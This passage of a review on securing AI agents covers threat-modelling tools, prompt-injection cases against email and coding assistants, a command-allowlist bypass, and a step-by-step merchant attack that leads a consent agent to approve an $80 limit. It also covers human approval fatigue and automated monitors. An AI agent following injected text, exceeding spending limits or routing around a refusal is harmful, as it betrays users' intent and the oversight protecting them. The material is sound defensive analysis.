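An owner can't consent to instructions they can't see. But the GitHub assistant's developers regarded tagging a bug report as consent to anything the assistant then did. By their reasoning, the account manager's morning request to the email assistant would count as consent to any instructions in that day's emails.

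The developers also thought that pattern matching was enough to keep commands safe. They drew up a list of permitted commands from those the assistant often used in benchmark tests, and they banned some dangerous options. But nobody had worked out everything the permitted commands could do, and several have little-known features that can start other programs. A command that matched the permitted list also skipped the check against the banned list, so an attacker could attach a banned command to a permitted one.

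Finally, the developers assumed their cloud infrastructure was safe because it had already hosted other applications. Those applications performed fixed tasks, while an agent could run new code in response to a stranger's text. The monitoring system raised no alarm because the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service rather than an outside address.

These assumptions are errors about endorsement, policies and trust boundaries, three of the judgements in the table. Professional developers in organisations with formal reviews made these errors, so ordinary software experience isn't always enough to avoid them. But two tests can't show how common such errors are, or whether a threat model would have prevented them.

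### Whether software can supply the expertise

A language model might provide security expertise when it is scarce. Three recent tools take different approaches to this, but none of their evaluations measured what share of a system's real threats the tool finds.

#### AegisShield

Grofsky built AegisShield for small organisations without security staff. The user describes the system, including how sensitive its data is and whether it connects to the internet. The tool draws on public databases of known flaws and current attacks, and an OpenAI model generates three threats for each STRIDE category, 18 in all. AegisShield also suggests defences and matches the threats to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

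To evaluate the tool, Grofsky ran it 30 times on each of 15 published case studies in which experts had listed 243 threats. The tool's descriptions were slightly easier to read than the experts'. Grofsky also compared their meaning by converting the threats into vectors and calculating their similarity, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.51, and only about 7% of the comparisons reached 0.7, the threshold for a close match.

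A low average isn't surprising, since two threats can both be valid without being alike. The definition of success is a bigger problem. A batch of 18 threats counted as successful if at least one closely matched a threat the experts had listed. By this measure, between 63% and 100% of batches succeeded, depending on the case study. But the experts listed 16 threats per system on average, so a batch could succeed while missing 15 of them.

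#### ASTRIDE

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. In its tool, several vision models each list the threats they find in an image of the system's diagram, and another model combines the lists into one threat model.

Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with the threats already marked. They measured how closely the models' output matched the marked answers during training, and showed examples from before and after. After training, one model found context poisoning and unsafe tool use in a diagram where it had previously found only prompt injection. The examples are encouraging, but the researchers give no detection rate, and the training measurements suggest that the models partly memorised the training examples.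 The tool also depends on the diagram being complete. If the firm left the notes out of its drawing, ASTRIDE could not detect that the assistant has a memory.

#### ThreatForest

Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026), in *THREATFOREST*, describe a tool from Amazon's cloud business that starts from a system's source code and so doesn't need a diagram:

1. A model reads the code and describes the system's services, logins and data flows. The user corrects the description.
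2. Another model interviews the user about anything the code doesn't show.
3. A third model writes the threats, stating for each one who the attacker is, what access they have, what they can do and what harm results. The user reviews the list.
4. For each threat, the tool builds an attack tree, matches the steps to known techniques and proposes defences.
5. A conventional program estimates how likely an attacker is to reach each step and compiles a report.

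Conventional programs also check the output of most stages, but only for structural errors, such as a missing field or a reference to a part that doesn't exist.

Leo and colleagues ran the tool on seven sample applications. A panel of language models scored the results from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning acceptable and 0.75 good. The threats averaged 0.63, the attack trees 0.64 and the defences 0.68. The tool matched nearly every step to a known technique, but the panel accepted only 29% of the matches. AegisShield's reported success rate of 85.4% for the same kind of matching seems to measure only whether AegisShield found a technique, so it may be weak evidence that the technique was right.

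The tool listed 12 threats for every application, from a chatbot to a car-manufacturing system. The number probably reflects the tool's design more than the applications. A single request to the same model scored slightly higher overall than the tool (0.68 against 0.63) and cost $1.33 instead of $7.78, but it produced about a third as many attack steps.

#### What the tools leave to people

The case for automation is stronger than these evaluations suggest. None of the three tools used a 2026 model, and the students' results show that human beginners set a low standard for tools to beat. The tool that Adamov and colleagues built also provides some direct evidence, because at its best it covered nearly all the known flaws in their test. But there is still little research. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026) reviews 21 studies of language models in secure software development, only three of which cover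 threat modelling and security planning, in a narrow range of settings.

In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 159 developers wrote code with or without Google's Gemini. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but using Gemini made no significant difference to security.

A tool can help a beginner list more threats, but the beginner then has to judge them. ThreatForest's users don't have to be security experts, yet Leo and colleagues say experts must review its output before anyone relies on it. At the third step, the tool prompts the user to check whether any threats are missing, which is hard for the people who most need the tool. The small firm would probably do best to run such a tool more than once, ask a developer to discard threats that don't apply, and pay a specialist for a few hours to look for missing ones.

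### Ready-made secure components

Eykholt and colleagues argue that agents have become too complex for typical developers and users to secure. They propose that researchers provide components that are safe without special knowledge, such as a ready-made sandbox that a developer can add with a simple call.

Parameterised queries are an encouraging precedent because developers can use them to stop SQL injection without knowing how to write an attack. A good sandbox would also have limited much of the damage in the penetration tests, since it could have blocked outgoing connections and access to other projects' code, whichever command the attacker used.

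But it would not have stopped the bug-fixing assistant from proposing a harmful fix, because proposing fixes is its job. It also would not stop the email assistant from sending one customer's record to another, because the assistant can do that using only permitted calls. To prevent that leak, the firm needs labels and a policy.

Suppliers could provide some of these too. The developer of a mail tool could label the display name as untrusted and the confirmed domain as trusted, and every firm that used the tool would benefit. An agent program could treat all other outside data as untrusted unless someone marks it as trusted. Mistakes would then more often block legitimate work than let an attack through, and staff would notice them sooner.

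A supplier can't know which of the firm's customers share an email service with strangers, or whether a customer's accountant may receive that customer's reports, so the firm has to make these decisions itself and review them when its customers or tools change. It can make them easier by giving the assistant less to do. For example, if the assistant only drafts reports, the firm doesn't need a rule about who may receive the assistant's emails, but the account manager has to check every address.

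## The dependence on human review

If the email assistant only drafts reports, the account manager is the last check on every address. People are also the last check on a list of threats before a team acts on it, and on the suspicious flows that a tracing tool reports.

| Task | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer can't see | How many items arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating a list of threats | A description of each threat, often with a severity score and a proposed defence | Threats that nobody listed, and parts missing from the diagram | From 12 per system (ThreatForest) to 48 (the payments catalogue) |
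| Judging flagged flows | A source, a sink and a route between them | Flows the tracer missed, and often whether the action was legitimate | In ACaM's scan, about 3 critical and 42 lesser paths per agent; from logs, a steady stream |
| Approving an action | The agent's next command or tool call | The earlier steps behind it, and often its full effect | Dozens in one task, sometimes hundreds in a session |

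Validating a list of threats is the least rushed of these jobs, because a team does it once per design and can take a week. The reviewer can strike out threats that don't apply, but can't tell from the list which threats are missing.

New flows are flagged in the logs for as long as the agent runs, and if attacks are rare, most of the flags will be false alarms. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless scenarios in TaintBench. At that rate, if the email assistant handled 1,000 emails and one was malicious, the account manager would have to go through about 80 false alarms to find one attack. The firm's rate could well be higher, because nearly all its emails are about the same few topics.

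Agents that do security tasks themselves, such as investigating alerts, could take over some of this work, but few published designs give people a defined role. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on such agents and classes 95 as fully autonomous. In eight, a person supervises and can step in; in five, the agent stops for a person at key decisions; and in three, the two work together throughout. Some papers fall into more than one group. Researchers often test these agents in isolated environments where mistakes do no harm, so the figures may overstate how much autonomy companies would allow.

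Approval requests are the most disruptive, because they interrupt other work. Asking a programming agent to restructure a program's login code can trigger dozens of these requests, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026). An attacker may also be able to influence a request's content.

### A $50 purchase with an $80 limit

Aviv and colleagues demonstrate this with a user who wants a camera for no more than $50 and signs the purchase limits in advance. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which, the consent agent, compares the proposed limits with the user's request and should warn the user about any difference.

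1. An update to the consent agent's prompt loosens its rule. It used to give a warning whenever the proposed amount was above the user's limit or a restriction was missing. Now it accepts such differences if the surrounding text seems to justify them. The merchant can exploit this change without having caused it.
2. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the recipient of the payment will be settled at checkout.
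3. The merchant's quote tool returns a price range of $50 to $80 and names no recipient. The shopping agent turns this into proposed limits of up to $80, payable to anyone.
4. The consent agent accepts the merchant's text as a good reason for both differences and gives no warning.
5. The approval screen describes the task as buying one camera for an expected $50. It presents the $80 maximum and the open choice of recipient as headroom for the checkout. The user sees no warning and approves.
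6. The merchant issues a signed checkout for the same camera at $80, and the shopping agent signs the purchase. The signatures are valid and the price is within the limits.

The $80 was on the screen, so the user could have objected. But the explanation for it came from the merchant, who stood to gain, and the agent that was supposed to point out the discrepancy had read the same explanation.

A check of two lines would have stopped the purchase:

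```
if proposed_maximum > user_maximum: reject
if recipient is missing and user did not allow any recipient: reject
```

The first line compares $80 with $50 and rejects the limits, whatever the catalogue contains. Aviv and colleagues recommend running this check in the software that displays the approval screen, which they assume contains no language model. That software should also show the exact maximum and state clearly that the limits name no recipient. Merchant text may be used as a source for a price, but never as a reason to raise a limit.

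The check depends on a reliable record of the user's $50 figure, so the software should store it before the agent reads any catalogue. If the user had asked for "a reasonably priced camera", the check would have no figure to compare. The demonstration also assumes that the user approves, so it doesn't show how many people would.

### How often people approve without looking

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest measurement of how often human reviewers reject dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more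 prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures to support a switch to automated review. But its records of real use suggest a similar problem. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are probably safe, so this proves little by itself. However, the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely.

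Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways to avoid them: a sandbox, which is safe but takes work to configure, and a setting that turns off every permission check. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent to stop asking about system commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

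Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review, and 21% said they often did so when the agent wanted to read passwords and other sensitive files. Among developers who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

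Developers who knew about the risks didn't report more careful approval either. The figure was 70% among those who had heard of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, and 43% among those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The developers were volunteers reporting their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general, but they do suggest that warning the account manager about prompt injection won't be enough.

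Code reviewers seem to become less strict over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code from the agents could explain part of this shift.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes the incidents in 105 of 290 reports partly to poor user review. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do, so reading it more closely wouldn't help.

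### Whether people should be the main safeguard

Wang and colleagues argue that people can't be removed from agent security, because only the user knows what they intended. A request like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what a checker would need to know, and a more capable model can't supply facts the user never gave. If a second language model checks the first, an attacker may be able to fool both with the same text. When the user states a rule directly, such as one that limits the agent to a single folder, the checker doesn't have to guess what the user meant.

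In an April 2026 review of 21 agent products, 15 asked for approval during a run, 16 let users restrict what the agent could reach, and 14 accepted written rules. None used a model to check actions against the user's request, and none let users label data as trusted or untrusted.

This last argument quickly became dated. In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic review, in which a model checks each action, the default in Claude Code for most of its subscription plans. OpenAI's Codex has an automatic review mode too. The popularity of approval prompts also doesn't show that they work. Wang and colleagues complain that prompts turn users into "OK-button machines", though they want to improve the prompts rather than reduce human review. They point to browser security warnings, which most users ignored until researchers redesigned them.

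The opposing view is that approval isn't a security boundary, and that security should depend on fixed rules enforced by software. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* argues the first point, based on an earlier Anthropic figure that 93% of prompts were approved. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls human authorisation highly reliable but hard to scale. The 13.6% catch rate suggests that reliability can't be separated from scale, because reliability falls as the number of prompts grows.

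In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for enforced rules. Their monitor records what each file came from and compares every consequential action with the user's stated restrictions, without using a language model. They tested it in 120 attack runs on each of two agents with small open models. When software blocked everything the monitor flagged or couldn't assess, runs with an unauthorised action fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

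But the monitor relied on information about what the user wanted. It detected 86% of violations that built up over several steps, and only 38% when the researchers removed the comparison with the user's restrictions.

People don't necessarily write good rules, either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants allowed or denied every action, some decided only on requests that a model passed to them, and some wrote four rules in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among the 113 participants, the rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. One likely reason is that each rule covered a whole category of consequences, so it couldn't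 distinguish an action the user had asked for from a similar one the user hadn't.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because Wang and colleagues count writing a rule as human participation, and every enforced rule starts with somebody stating what they want. The evidence favours getting a specific statement early, such as permission to spend $50 at a named shop, over asking for a new judgement at every step. Somebody still has to decide the cases that the rules don't cover.

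A model can make some of these decisions without getting tired. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point and still missed 110 commands. In a separate test with attacks designed to defeat it, the reviewer missed 7% even after improvements. Anthropic still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if such changes are rare enough to get proper attention.

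### Asking less often and showing more

An agent program with taint labels can run every call that its policies allow and ask a person only when a call would break a policy. Suppose the email assistant handles 30 requests a day with five tool calls each. If the account manager had to approve every call, they would get 150 prompts a day. With labels, only the quote requests need approval, because the supplier isn't permitted to read customers' emails. If ten of the 30 requests need a quote, the manager gets ten prompts.

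Approving ten nearly identical, harmless prompts a day would soon become a habit too. The firm should therefore write a rule that lets product names and quantities go to the supplier, and keep the prompts for anything unusual. The program should refuse some violations without asking. For example, there is no good reason to send Ben's record to Ada. Similarly, Anthropic's reviewer never approves sending secrets outside. A user who wants to send them has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally.

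Wang and colleagues cite a research system, RTBAS, as evidence that asking for human review selectively can work. In its tests, RTBAS stopped all the targeted attacks and reduced the agent's usefulness by only 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted this approach.

With fewer prompts, each one can contain more information. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 volunteers, who each used one of four approval screens to judge six harmless and six unsafe requests. In one case, the user has told the agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", but hidden text in a supplier's note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Both the recipient and the tool are permitted, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

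| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

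The last screen shows that the attachment contains data from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting steps. The reviewer then decides whether that breaks the instruction. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further drop from 32.5% to 24.2% could be due to chance, and the new arrangement didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of steps.

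Even with the best screen, volunteers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half the requests they saw were unsafe, and they would probably be less alert in ordinary work, where attacks are rare. Volunteers using the plainest screen still rejected 45% of unsafe requests, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The two tasks differed in many ways, but one possible reason is that the volunteers had nothing to do but review.

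Hossain and colleagues also suggest asking people only when the software can't decide. Their monitor returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. In a test of 240 actions, half of them violations, it returned "unknown" eight times, so a person would have reviewed eight actions instead of 240. The monitor wrongly cleared seven violations, which nobody would have reviewed. It also needs good records, and when the researchers withheld some of them and blocked every unknown, the agent completed only 77% of its harmless tasks.

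Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to make lasting permissions safer. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 study participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. With ordinary prompts, that choice gives the agent unlimited use of the tool. The paper's design offers narrower permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, so a careless click does less damage.

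Such permissions should expire. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A program that learned from the account manager's past clicks might mainly learn to approve requests. The researchers also recommend letting users reject a whole approach, not just a single action. Otherwise, if the manager refuses to let the assistant email a customer's record to an outside address, the assistant might try to include the same details in a quote request.

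The firm can also test whether its account manager still reads the prompts. As in Anthropic's experiment, it could occasionally insert a fake dangerous request that does nothing if the manager approves it.
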